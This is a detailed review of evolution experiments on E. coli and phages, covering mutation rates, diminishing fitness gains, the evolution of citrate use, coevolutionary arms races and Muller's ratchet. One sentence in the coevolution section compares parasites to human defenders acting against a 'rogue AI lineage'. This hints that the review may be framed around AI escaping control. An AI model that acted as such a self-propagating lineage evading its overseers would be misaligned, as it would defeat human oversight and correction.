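A high enough mutation rate can also reduce fitness in the bacteria's usual medium. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018), Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues engineered strains with four different mutation rates and let eight populations of each evolve for 3,000 generations. They measured fitness as peak growth rate relative to each strain's ancestor, with zero meaning no change.

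| Starting mutation rate, relative to normal | Fitness change by generation 1,000 | Fitness change by generation 3,000 | Final mutation rate, as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 206% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 22 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 139 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 18% |

The strain with the highest mutation rate was ahead after 1,000 generations and last after 3,000. Several of its populations gained fitness and then lost it, some returning to about the ancestor's level. The strain's mutation rate also fell by more than 80% on average. The strain with a 22-fold mutation rate gained the most, but it started with much lower fitness than the others, so it had more room to improve.

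Standard mathematical models could not explain such large losses at this mutation rate. The LTEE's hypermutators have comparable rates but don't show the same reversal. Sprouffske and colleagues estimated 0.036 point mutations per genome per generation for their fastest strain, while a *mutT* hypermutator from another study had 0.061. Population size is a likely reason for the difference. Their populations had an effective size of 42,500 to 92,800 cells, compared with the 5 million that start each day's culture in the LTEE, and selection removes harmful mutations less reliably in smaller populations. But the engineered strain also had a different combination of repair faults, so the experiments don't isolate population size as the cause.

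Hypermutation doesn't always bring even a temporary advantage. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment*, hypermutator populations accumulated more mutations than normal ones but ended up no fitter. Their mutation rates fell towards normal during the experiment, which may partly explain the result.

### Height and shape of the fitness curve

In the diminishing-returns model, the mutation rate affects b, which sets the pace of the power law, but not the exponent a, which sets how strongly the curve bends. If extra mutations make a population adapt r times as fast, its fitness curve becomes

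W = (1 + rbt)^a

This is the original curve with time compressed. With the values fitted to the LTEE, relative fitness W at generation 50,000 is 1.70 for r = 1 and 1.81 for r = 2. If a 100-fold higher mutation rate made adaptation 100 times as fast, W would be 2.62.

The slowdown would be the same in each case. Over the following 10,000 generations, the population with a W of 1.70 and the one with a W of 2.62 would each gain about 1.7%. Once rbt is much larger than 1, the proportional gain per generation is close to a / t, which does not depend on r. Faster mutation puts a population further along a flattening curve, but its fitness no longer grows by a larger percentage in each generation. If fitness has a fixed ceiling instead, a higher mutation rate brings the population to the ceiling sooner but does not raise it.

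The LTEE data fit this picture, since the early hypermutators were somewhat fitter but their improvement also slowed. The data are too imprecise to show that the exponent is exactly the same, and the spin-glass simulations suggest it may differ, because populations with different mutation rates reached the same fitness by different routes and had different improvements left. The value of r can also change. In Ara−1, the mutation rate fell once improvements had become small, which would remove part of the hypermutator's extra speed. In Sprouffske and colleagues' smaller populations, a high mutation rate did change the shape of the curve, turning an early rise into a stall or a decline.

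## New niches: citrate use, coexisting types and changed environments

A higher mutation rate moves a population along its fitness curve faster, but the curve still flattens. Entering a new niche, such as using a different food or growing in a different part of the flask, might allow larger gains because the population has not yet used up the improvements that matter there. New niches have opened inside the LTEE flasks, and other researchers have created one by moving LTEE bacteria into a different medium. These cases bear on three distinct claims: that a new niche brings large new gains, that those gains slow down in turn, and that fitness in the old environment need not rise while this happens.

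### A second food in the flask

The LTEE's medium contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, and both molecules have six carbon atoms. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present because it can't bring citrate into the cell. It has a gene for a suitable transporter, *citT*, but the gene is active only without oxygen. A cell that could activate the gene in the presence of oxygen would have a large food supply that its competitors couldn't use. For about 31,000 generations, no such cell established itself in any of the twelve populations.

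Citrate users then evolved in the population Ara−3. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced 29 clones from that population and found the mutation responsible. In the citrate users, a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters appeared at least twice in a row, and the join between the copies put *citT* under the control of the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, and the *rnk* promoter works in air. When the team inserted this arrangement into an Ara−3 clone that could not use citrate, the clone grew on citrate, but very poorly. It started more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, whereas the LTEE's transfers come every 24 hours. The altered clone still had a 1.0% fitness advantage over its parent in the LTEE's medium.

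The earliest citrate user found in the frozen samples, from generation 31,500, used citrate only weakly. Much stronger users had evolved by generation 33,000. They soon made up most of the population, which grew several-fold, but cells that couldn't use citrate survived alongside them.

In 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski tested whether citrate use took so long to evolve because the mutation was extremely rare or because earlier mutations had to prepare the genome for it. They took 270 clones from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Seventeen new citrate users arose from 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) also reports finding none among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. For the ancestor, this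 puts the rate below 3.6 mutants per ten trillion cell divisions. The cells in an LTEE flask divide about 500 million times a day, so even at that rate one flask would produce a citrate user only about every 15 years, and would probably lose it at the next transfer.

The earlier mutations also made the new ability more effective. Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new arrangement into four strains. The strain from the lineage that had produced the citrate users grew well on citrate, while the ancestor and clones from two other Ara−3 lineages grew slowly and erratically. This epistasis is the opposite of diminishing returns. In digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, complex functions also depend on simpler ones that evolved earlier.

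In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) traced part of this preparation to a mutation in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. The mutation removed a form of inhibition on the enzyme, which helped cells feed on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) reports that taking in citrate was harmful before the bacteria adapted to acetate, and that this adaptation seems to have made it slightly beneficial.

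The slowdown probably also helped citrate use evolve. A lineage with a 1% advantage would have had little chance against the much stronger mutations of the experiment's first months. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that citrate use depended on this competition easing before the population lost its potential to evolve it. Shrinking gains on glucose therefore gave a weak citrate user time to improve.

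### How rare was the step?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent citrate users in as few as 12 to 100 generations. In some of their flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, a little glucose or glycerol allowed about six generations of growth, and the bacteria then had only citrate until the weekly transfer. At least six of the citrate users came from the LTEE's own ancestral strain, after 63 days. A strain without *citT* never produced any. The four mutants the team sequenced had the same kinds of change as Ara−3, with duplications and a new promoter for *citT*. The team concluded that citrate use was rare in the LTEE because of the experimental conditions, and that "no new genetic information" had evolved.

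Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggest why the conditions could matter so much. On their account, the process starts with a common but unstable duplication of the whole citrate region, which slightly improves growth on citrate when oxygen runs low in a dense culture. Further copies of the region then give the rare promoter mutation more places to occur. But cells lose such duplications at about 1% per generation, and the extra DNA probably slows their growth on glucose. With fresh glucose and a 100-fold dilution every day, the duplication tends to disappear before the next step can happen, while a week on citrate allows much more time for that step.

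Some stepwise process of this kind seems necessary to explain the 63-day result. At LTEE densities, one of Van Hofwegen and colleagues' 50-millilitre flasks would hold about 2.5 billion cells. If citrate use required a single mutation at the highest rate the replays allow for the ancestor, the chance of a mutant arising in nine weekly cycles would have been less than 1%. However, genome sequences from the early LTEE don't show the proposed duplications. Roth and Maisnier-Patin think the cells may have lost them before anyone sequenced their DNA.

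Blount and Lenski published a reply, quoted at length in the biology blog Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016). They point out that their own replays sometimes produced citrate users within weeks, when bacteria with the right genetic background grew on plates with citrate as the food. They argue that finding conditions that speed up the process doesn't change how slow and rare it was in the LTEE, where nobody was selecting for it. On the question of new information, they compare the rearranged genes to a new book made of old words. That part of the dispute extends beyond microbiology, since Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a news report for *The Scientist*, Taylor called the debate "more about semantics than science".

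The objection weakens one reading of the replays, in which *E. coli* needs tens of thousands of generations of preparation before it can use citrate at all. It doesn't change the result under the LTEE's own conditions, where none of the other eleven populations had begun to use the citrate in their flasks after 70,000 generations. A rich food supply can therefore go unused for decades even when a few changes to existing genes would let bacteria use it, because the intermediate steps have to be beneficial under the conditions the bacteria face each day.

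### Refinement and its costs

The first citrate users wasted most of the carbon they took in. The CitT transporter brings in a citrate molecule by expelling a smaller one such as succinate, so six carbon atoms enter the cell and four leave. Another transporter, DctA, can recover the succinate. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a letter about the dispute, explains that the LTEE's strain needs a mutation to produce DctA, but K-12, the source of most of Van Hofwegen and colleagues' citrate users, does not.

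Several changes had strengthened Ara−3's ability to use citrate by generation 33,000. One citrate user had a mutation that affected *dctA*, and the number of copies of the new *citT* arrangement had risen, reaching nine in one clone. Blount and colleagues found that extra copies alone could turn a clone that didn't use citrate into a strong citrate user. The lineage also lost a DNA repair gene between generations 33,000 and 36,000 and became a hypermutator. Citrate use may have given the broken gene more chances to spread alongside beneficial mutations, but other populations became hypermutators without using citrate, so the timing may be a coincidence.

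The *gltA* mutation that had helped citrate use evolve became harmful once cells depended heavily on citrate, because they grow best on it when the enzyme encoded by *gltA* is inactive. Quandt and colleagues found that some of the refinement came from various later mutations in the same gene, which reduced the enzyme's activity again.

Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, tested how far citrate use could be refined. They founded 24 populations from citrate users of generation 33,000 and kept half on citrate alone and half in the normal medium for 2,500 generations. The citrate-only populations accumulated an average of 19.5 mutations each, against 13.7 in the others, which the team attributes at least partly to stronger selection. All twelve citrate-only populations evolved to grow faster on citrate and to start growing sooner.

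The competitions gave much less clear results. Eight of the twelve citrate-only populations had higher average fitness on citrate than their ancestors, but the measurements varied so widely between repeats that only two of the gains were convincing. Two clones from these populations were substantially less fit than their ancestors in the medium where they had evolved. Unusually many of the bacteria also died. The table gives the share of dead cells after 24 hours, when a transfer would normally happen.

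| Clone | Normal medium (glucose and citrate) | Citrate only |
|---|---|---|
| LTEE ancestor | 10.7% | Cannot grow |
| Citrate user, generation 33,000 | 29.6% | 33.1% |
| Citrate user, generation 50,000 | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| Generation-33,000 clone after 2,500 more generations on citrate alone | 25.3% | 53.0% |
| Generation-33,000 clone after 2,500 more generations in normal medium | 12.4% | 51.6% (one culture) |

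By generation 50,000, Ara−3 had been using citrate for almost 20,000 generations, and the clone from that point had the highest death rate of all in the normal medium. These figures can't establish a trend because each row covers only one clone. A lineage can also gain overall while more of its cells die, as long as the survivors multiply fast enough. But the figures suggest that the population had not overcome some of the problems that came with the new food. Entering the niche made the population several times larger within about 1,500 generations, but adapting fully to it has proved much harder.

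### Types that live alongside each other

Bacteria can also create niches for one another, even in a flask with a single food. In Ara−2, one lineage forms large colonies on agar (L) and another small ones (S). They have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations because one feeds on acetate that the other releases. Rozen and Lenski showed in 2000 that each type increases when it is rare. Suppose S gains 2% per generation on L when it makes up a tenth of the population, and loses 2% when it makes up half. Its share then settles between those levels, so neither type takes over. Plucain and colleagues later found that three mutations in regulatory genes together were enough for S to invade and persist. The particular versions of those genes mattered, so this niche, like citrate use, depended on epistasis.

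Good and colleagues' sequencing showed long-lived coexistence in most of the twelve populations, not just Ara−2. Citrate use led to another case in Ara−3. The citrate users release succinate and similar compounds, and both they and the cells that couldn't use citrate evolved to grow on these compounds. This helped the cells that couldn't use citrate survive for some 10,000 generations before dying out, so a niche of this kind can also disappear.

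Where the environment has more structure, new types can appear within days. Rainey and Travisano reported in 1998 that the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, left in unshaken tubes of broth, repeatedly split into three main types. One lived in the liquid, one formed a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful, and one grew at the bottom. The split did not develop in shaken tubes, where conditions were the same throughout. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) report in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* that a population's history can restrict such splits even in a structured environment.

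A lineage may also keep the ability to fill a niche that another type occupies. When Ascensao and colleagues isolated one type from two-type LTEE communities, it split into two coexisting types again. The new type resembled the missing one in several growth traits but differed in others, such as how it survived after the food ran out. They conclude in their abstract that even a community of two strains may still be able to diversify in other ways. A competition assay on the isolated type before the split would not have shown that it could diversify again.

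Coexistence makes a single fitness curve harder to interpret. If S gains a helpful mutation, its share may settle at 40% instead of 30%, and L may then adapt through a mutation of its own. Both lineages are adapting, but part of their gain is an advantage over each other, which may not show up as a higher W against the ancestor. Parasites can also keep selection going by evolving in response to their hosts.

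### A changed medium

Researchers can also open a niche by changing the medium. Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026) did this in *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*. They started with six founders, the LTEE's ancestor and one clone from each of five of its populations at generation 50,000. They set up four populations from each founder, two in the LTEE's usual medium and two in a medium with ten times as much glucose but one-fiftieth of the nitrogen source, so that nitrogen ran out first. All 24 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations, or about five months.

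In the nitrogen-limited medium, the evolved clones were on average 56% fitter than their founders. In the usual medium, their fitness did not change significantly (P = 0.173, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 17% of the time). Donofrio and colleagues note that the LTEE populations took at least 20,000 generations to gain as much on limited glucose. Evidently, after tens of thousands of generations of adapting to scarce glucose, the bacteria could still improve greatly when nitrogen was scarce instead.

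The exact ratio between the two rates deserves less weight. The team measured only one clone from each population, and it could not measure the Ara−2 lines directly in the nitrogen-limited medium because they did not form colonies reliably. The 56% is also an average over founders with very different histories. W depends on the competitor too, so equal percentages in two media may not represent equal improvements.

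In the usual medium, the two populations that started from the LTEE's ancestor gained an average of 27% in fitness over 1,000 generations, while the ten that started from 50,000-generation clones gained 3%, which is within the noise. The medium and the number of generations were the same, so the difference is probably due to how long the founders' ancestors had already spent there. The LTEE's medium was itself a new environment in 1988, and its twelve fitness curves are the best record of what happens after a niche opens, which is a rapid rise followed by a long slowdown. Donofrio and colleagues measured fitness only at the start and end, so their experiment can't show whether the gains under nitrogen limitation had begun to shrink by generation 1,000. The models and the mutation-transfer experiments give no reason to expect those gains to escape the same slowdown.

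The P value of 0.173 comes from separate populations that never left the old medium, and the team tested every clone only where it had evolved, so the value is not evidence of how the nitrogen-adapted bacteria would perform back in the old medium. The citrate experiments provide better evidence on this point. Blount and colleagues kept twelve populations on citrate alone. All twelve were growing faster on citrate, but three became clearly less fit in the normal medium. Anyone who tested those three only in the normal medium would think they were declining.

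How long adaptation can stay fast therefore depends on how often new niches open. In more than 70,000 generations, only one of the twelve LTEE populations evolved to use an entirely new food supply, citrate, and it could do so only because of its particular history. A laboratory that changed the medium every thousand generations could probably keep producing large gains for much longer. But each gain would be measured in a different environment, so the gains could not be multiplied together into a single W, and some of the earlier ones might be lost.

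## Coevolution with parasites: change without end, and whether it is improvement

New niches open rarely, but a parasite that evolves in response to its host constantly changes the host's environment. Human defenders might do the same to a rogue AI lineage. The LTEE has no such parasites because its ancestral strain carries no viruses. Other biologists have grown bacteria together with bacteriophages (phages), viruses that attach to a molecule on a bacterium's surface, multiply inside the cell and then burst it.

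Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that conflicts of this kind keep evolution going. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the idea as species having to keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, while on average their fitness stays the same. If so, a parasite could keep evolution from slowing down without making the host any better off.

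### Testing hosts against past and future parasites

Much of the evidence comes from the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2. Every two days, researchers move 1% of each culture, bacteria and phages together, into fresh broth. They also freeze samples at intervals so they can later expose bacteria from one date to phages from the same date, an earlier one or a later one.

Suppose bacteria from day 20 resist 90% of the phages from day 10, 60% of those from day 20 and 30% of those from day 30. The bacteria have improved against earlier phages, and the phages later improve against the bacteria. If bacteria from day 30 also resist 60% of the phages from day 30, neither side has gained on the other. Researchers can therefore find steady progress or none in the same frozen samples, depending on which opponents they choose.

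Buckling and Rainey ran this experiment in 2002. According to *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (2012), the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria. In early experiments on *E. coli*, by contrast, coevolution lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles, according to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (2014). In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phage then evolves to overcome it. Coevolution ended when a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not evolve to infect.

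### Does an evolving host speed up change?

To isolate the effect of host evolution on the phages, Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, let six phage populations coevolve with their bacteria and kept the host constant for another six. To keep it constant, they killed the bacteria at every transfer with chloroform, which leaves phages intact, and added ten million fresh cells of the ancestral strain. They sequenced the phages after 12 transfers, or 24 days.

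The coevolving phages had mutations at an average of 52.8 positions in the genome, compared with 37.5 in the phages that faced a fixed host. Their genetic distance from the ancestor, which also reflects how common each mutation had become, was about twice as large (22.7 versus 11.1). Population sizes did not differ significantly, so a larger supply of mutants probably does not explain the difference. Four genes that probably help the phage attach to its host account for about four-fifths of the extra distance, while most other genes changed by similar amounts in both treatments. The phages from the fixed-host populations could not infect any of the coevolved bacteria.

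In *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* (2011), Kashiwagi and Yomo report a similar effect in *E. coli* and the phage Qβ. Mutations fixed in the phage about three times as fast when the host could evolve. For a genome of about 4,200 letters, their rates work out to one fixed mutation every 24 generations, compared with one every 74 when the host could not evolve. One gene involved in infection makes up 30% of the genome but had 65.5% of the mutations.

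Paterson and colleagues' 24-day experiment was too short to show whether evolution against a fixed host would eventually slow down. In the longest test, reported in *Adaptive molecular evolution for 13,000 phage generations* (2005), Wichman, Millstein and Bull grew the phage φX174 for 180 days on a continuous supply of bacteria that had no chance to evolve resistance. After a slow first 20 days, mutations built up at a nearly constant rate of about 11 every 20 days, and most seemed helpful.

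Their explanation was that the phages were competing with each other. When phages greatly outnumber bacteria, several infect the same cell and compete for its resources. Once a mutation that helps a phage compete has spread, later mutants must compete against phages that carry it. Later work with the same phage fits this explanation. In *Selection Affects Genes Involved in Replication during Long-Term Evolution*, Brown, Millstein and colleagues (2013) grew φX174 for 50 days on two different hosts and reported signs of selection on genes for copying the phage's DNA. However, a constant rate of mutation does not show that the later phages produced more offspring than the earlier ones. In the LTEE, too, mutations kept fixing long after the gains from them had become small.

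### Arms races slow down as well

*Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025) divides coevolution into two main patterns. In an arms race, each new defence or means of infection adds to the earlier ones, so the ranges of resistance and infectivity keep widening. In fluctuating selection, specialised types become more or less frequent depending on which opponents are common at the time, and a lost defence may become useful again.

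Buckling and Rainey had seen mostly an arms race. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Hall and colleagues followed the same bacterium and phage for about 400 bacterial generations. The arms race slowed while fluctuating selection continued, and resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values. Some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage or phages that could infect every host, so a lack of suitable mutations does not explain the levelling off.

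Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to drawbacks that grow as the arms race continues. If resistance to one more type of phage saves 4% of a lineage's cells in each generation, selection favours it when it reduces growth by 1%, but not when it reduces growth by 6%. If each further extension of a cell's defences reduces growth more than the one before, the arms race stops when the next extension's loss in growth would exceed its benefit. Escalation can therefore have diminishing returns even when the opponent keeps evolving.

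Fluctuating selection also rules out a single scale of fitness like the one de Visser and Lenski found in the LTEE population Ara−1. Type B may replace type A, and type C may replace B. Phages that specialise in C then become common, and A would do well again. Each replacement is an adaptation to the conditions at the time, but the population may end up where it began.

Which pattern dominates depends on the environment. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host-parasite coevolution* (2014), Lopez Pascua, Hall, Best and three co-workers varied the food supply. Richer food favoured the arms race, perhaps because well-fed cells can more easily tolerate the drawbacks of broad resistance. Gómez and Buckling found fluctuating selection when they moved *P. fluorescens* and its phage from broth into soil, a poorer habitat. But Buckling cautioned in The Scientist's *Evolution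 outside the lab* (2011) that this soil was still not a natural setting, because it contained only some of the common soil bacteria and lacked other enemies such as predatory protists.

### Fitness without the phage

The phage experiments show that an opponent can speed up molecular change. To find out how this affects the host's growth, Scanlan, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Coevolution with bacteriophages drives genome-wide host evolution*, compared bacteria that had evolved with and without phages for about 400 generations. They took one clone from each of six populations per treatment and let it compete against the ancestor with no phages present.

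| After about 400 generations | Without phages | With phages |
|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid-changing mutations per clone | 4.3 | 50 |
| Clones with at least ten times the ancestral mutation rate | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| W against the ancestor, with no phages present | About 1.25 | About 1.00 |
| Response to coevolved phages | Sensitive to all | Resistant to many |

The coevolved bacteria had more than ten times as many mutations as the other bacteria but grew no better than the ancestor. They were far better at surviving the phages, and would do better than the others in a flask full of coevolved phages. Although they had spent just as long in the same broth, they had acquired almost none of the growth-promoting mutations found in the other bacteria.

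Scanlan and colleagues tested whether phages had only delayed those mutations, either by keeping the population small or by favouring resistant lineages that outcompeted the fast growers. They took the six clones that had already adapted to the broth and exposed them to phages for 70 generations. The clones' fitness fell sharply, to a level indistinguishable from that of bacteria that had coevolved for 70 generations without first adapting to the broth. If phages had only delayed the mutations, the clones should have kept their head start.

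Scanlan and colleagues infer that the growth mutations stop helping once a cell has become resistant. Many of the resistance mutations changed the large surface molecules to which the phage attaches. If the new surface slows the uptake of nutrients, speeding up other parts of growth makes little difference. This is the same kind of negative epistasis that the rebuilt strains showed, except that here the interfering mutations are those that confer resistance. Scanlan and colleagues did not build strains with both kinds of mutation, which would be needed to prove this. The test also used only six clones, so it could have missed a small remaining benefit.

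The same pattern has since appeared in a different bacterium and phage. *Osmotic conditions shape fitness gains and resistance mechanisms during E. coli and T4 phage co-evolution* (2026) reports that *E. coli* and the phage T4 both gained fitness consistently when they evolved separately, but gained less, and sometimes lost fitness, when they evolved together. The bacteria that evolved alone often had mutations in three genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that reads genes. None of the coevolved populations had mutations in these genes.

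### More mutations, for a while

The number of mutations in Scanlan and colleagues' coevolved bacteria is a poor measure of adaptation, as it is in the LTEE's hypermutators. Most of the extra mutations came from raised mutation rates. The one coevolved clone that kept a normal rate had about as many mutations as the clones that evolved alone. More than 80% of the amino-acid changes in the coevolved bacteria had no obvious link to resistance, and many may be harmful.

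Pal and colleagues had already shown in 2007 that phages favour hypermutators. Within 200 generations, a quarter of their coevolving *P. fluorescens* populations had mutation rates 10 to 100 times the original, while no population without phages showed a significant change. In the LTEE, the first hypermutators did not appear until generation 2,500. Broken repair genes probably spread in both cases by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations, but this can happen more often with phages. Phages kill so many cells that a resistance mutation spreads very quickly, and they soon adapt, so the bacteria need another.

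However, the advantage of a high mutation rate may not last. In a later experiment, *P. fluorescens* hypermutators at first evolved too fast for their phages to keep up, but ended up no more resistant than normal bacteria. *Accelerated Genomic Evolution and Divergence of Escherichia coli Under Phage Infection Stress* (2026) emphasises insertion sequences, which also multiplied in the LTEE population Ara+1, as another source of rapid genome change under phage attack.

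### A new way into the cell

Coevolution can also lead to new abilities. The phage lambda normally infects *E. coli* by attaching its J protein to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. Meyer and colleagues grew the two together in 96 flasks, and in 24 of them the phage evolved to use a different surface protein, OmpF (*Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation in phage lambda*, 2012). The new ability needed four mutations. Meyer estimated the chance of all four arising at once at about one in a thousand trillion trillion (New York Times, 2012), yet phages repeatedly acquired them within weeks.

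They could do so because the early mutations were useful before the last one arrived. Those mutations improved the phage's binding to LamB, which helped once the bacteria had evolved to make less of it. Certain other bacterial mutations, however, prevented the new ability from evolving.

*Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* (2016) examined six phages with some of the necessary mutations. Four of them had a larger advantage over the ancestral phage when competing for coevolved bacteria than for ancestral ones. Three of those four grew more slowly on the coevolved bacteria than on the ancestral ones, which a competition assay alone would not have revealed. Their relative fitness rose because the ancestral phage's growth slowed even more.

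Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022, *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*) then measured how the phage's fitness landscape changed as its host evolved, by testing many combinations of J mutations on ancestral and resistant bacteria. The first step towards using OmpF was favoured only on the ancestral host, and later steps only on a resistant one. In computer simulations, phages were more likely to evolve the ability to use OmpF when the landscape changed partway through than when it stayed the same.

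The order and timing of the host's changes mattered too. When Gupta and colleagues reran the experiment with the host's evolution artificially accelerated, the phage did not evolve the ability to use OmpF. Resistant bacteria had apparently replaced the ancestral ones before the phage could take the first step toward it. An evolving opponent can therefore enable adaptations that would not arise in a constant environment, as also seems to happen with coevolving digital parasites and their hosts, but an opponent that evolves too fast can prevent those same adaptations.

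Lambda gained a lasting new way to infect bacteria, through OmpF, so it did more than return to an earlier state. But it is hard to call the phage better in general, because the new ability would have been much less useful if the bacteria had kept producing plenty of LamB.

### When one side stops evolving or dies out

Bacteria often evolve resistance that phages never overcome. Lenski and Levin argued in the 1980s that bacteria have more ways to change or lose a surface molecule than phages have of countering the change. Scanlan and colleagues' sequences support this for *P. fluorescens*, where a single mutation sometimes gave a bacterium broad resistance, while phages needed several mutations to infect the most resistant hosts.

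Conditions in the flask also affect which side survives. In *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations* (2016), Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison grew *P. fluorescens* and its phage with plentiful or scarce food, in mixed or still cultures. Phages were more likely to die out in mixed cultures and when food was scarce. High resistance in the bacteria contributed to extinction when food was scarce. Pal and colleagues found that hypermutator bacteria were also more likely to drive their phages extinct. *Trade-offs between receptor modification and fitness drive host-bacteriophage co-evolution* (2024) links the outcome to how much fitness a bacterium loses when it changes the molecule the phage attaches to. Resistant cells can take over completely if the loss is small, but if it is large, some susceptible cells are likely to survive and keep the phage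 going.

Once the phage is gone, the bacteria are back in an environment much like the LTEE's, where the remaining improvements are in growth. They may start out less fit than bacteria that never met a phage, because their defences still reduce their fitness, as do any harmful mutations that spread with those defences. Scanlan and colleagues tested for a recovery by growing their six coevolved clones without phages for 70 generations, and fitness did not rise significantly. The bacteria might have recovered later, by reversing their defences or through mutations that compensate for the harm, but the experiment was too short to tell. In populations this large, even a single mutant with a selection coefficient of 0.10 would need about twice as long to make up half of the cells.

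## Very small populations: Muller's ratchet and falling fitness

Most of the experiments described so far used populations of at least tens of thousands, large enough for selection to remove most seriously harmful mutations. In a very small population, chance can outweigh selection, and fitness can keep falling even in a constant environment. The geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964 how this happens in asexual organisms. Biologists call the process Muller's ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

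### How the ratchet turns

In the standard model, each individual acquires U new harmful mutations per generation on average, and each mutation lowers fitness by the same fraction, s. No mutation is helpful, and none reverses an earlier one. The individuals with the fewest mutations form the best class. This class shrinks as its members' offspring acquire new mutations and grows because its members reproduce faster than the rest. In a large population, the two effects balance.

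At that balance, the average individual carries U/s harmful mutations. The numbers follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of carrying none is e^(−U/s). In a population of N individuals, the best class therefore has

n₀ = N·e^(−U/s)

members. If U is 0.1 and s is 0.01, U/s is 10, and about one individual in 22,000 has no harmful mutations. A population of a million keeps about 45 of them. A population of ten thousand keeps 0.45 on average, so it will often have none at all.

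Now suppose that by chance all 45 die childless or have only mutated offspring. Individuals with one harmful mutation are then the best class. A mutation-free individual could reappear only through a back-mutation, which exactly reverses the damage, or through recombination, which combines the undamaged parts of two genomes. If neither happens, the loss is permanent. The population settles into a new balance with fitness 1% lower, and its new best class, again about 45 individuals, can be lost in the same way. Each loss is called a click of the ratchet. The process depends on copying errors, so it would not affect software that is copied exactly.

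Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations*, credit the formula for the size of the best class, n₀, to Haigh and explain that the rate at which the ratchet clicks depends on n₀ multiplied by s. The rate depends on s as well as n₀ because selection needs about 1/s generations, here 100, to restore the class after a chance dip. In that time, random births and deaths typically change a class of 45 by about 67 (the square root of 45/0.01), which is more than its whole size. They change a class of 4,540 by about 670, which it can easily survive.

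| Population (U = 0.1, s = 0.01) | Best class, n₀ | n₀ × s | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.005 | Frequent |
| 1 million | 45 | 0.45 | Frequent |
| 100 million | 4,540 | 45 | Very rare |

Even a million individuals are therefore too few to stop the ratchet at this mutation rate. In *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026) simulated populations of 10,000 individuals with U at 0.04 and s at 0.01, so the best class had about 183 individuals and n₀ × s was 1.8. Within 2,000 generations, 942 of the 1,000 populations had lost that class at least once. Heinzel and colleagues write that an exact formula for the rate of clicks "seems out of reach". Some common approximations are wrong by up to a factor of two.

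### Bottlenecks of a single individual

The simplest way to start the ratchet is to found each new population from one individual. Lin Chao did this in 1990 with φ6, a phage with RNA genes. When φ6 grows on a layer of bacteria, each particle leaves a clear spot of dead cells called a plaque, which contains its descendants. Chao picked one plaque at random, used it to infect a fresh layer, and repeated this 40 times in each of 20 lineages. Any mutation the founding particle carried, harmful or not, was fixed immediately. On average, the lineages lost about a fifth of their fitness.

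A later φ6 experiment by Burch and colleagues gave a similar decline. Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*, report that small harmful effects were more common than large ones, and that some lineages had more mutations than detectable drops in fitness. By 1992, Duarte and colleagues had seen the ratchet in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Novella (2016), in *Evolution in constant environments*, notes that experiments with many other viruses have given similar results, but that such experiments can't remove selection completely, because researchers never pick a virus too damaged to form a visible plaque. The measured losses therefore leave out the worst mutations.

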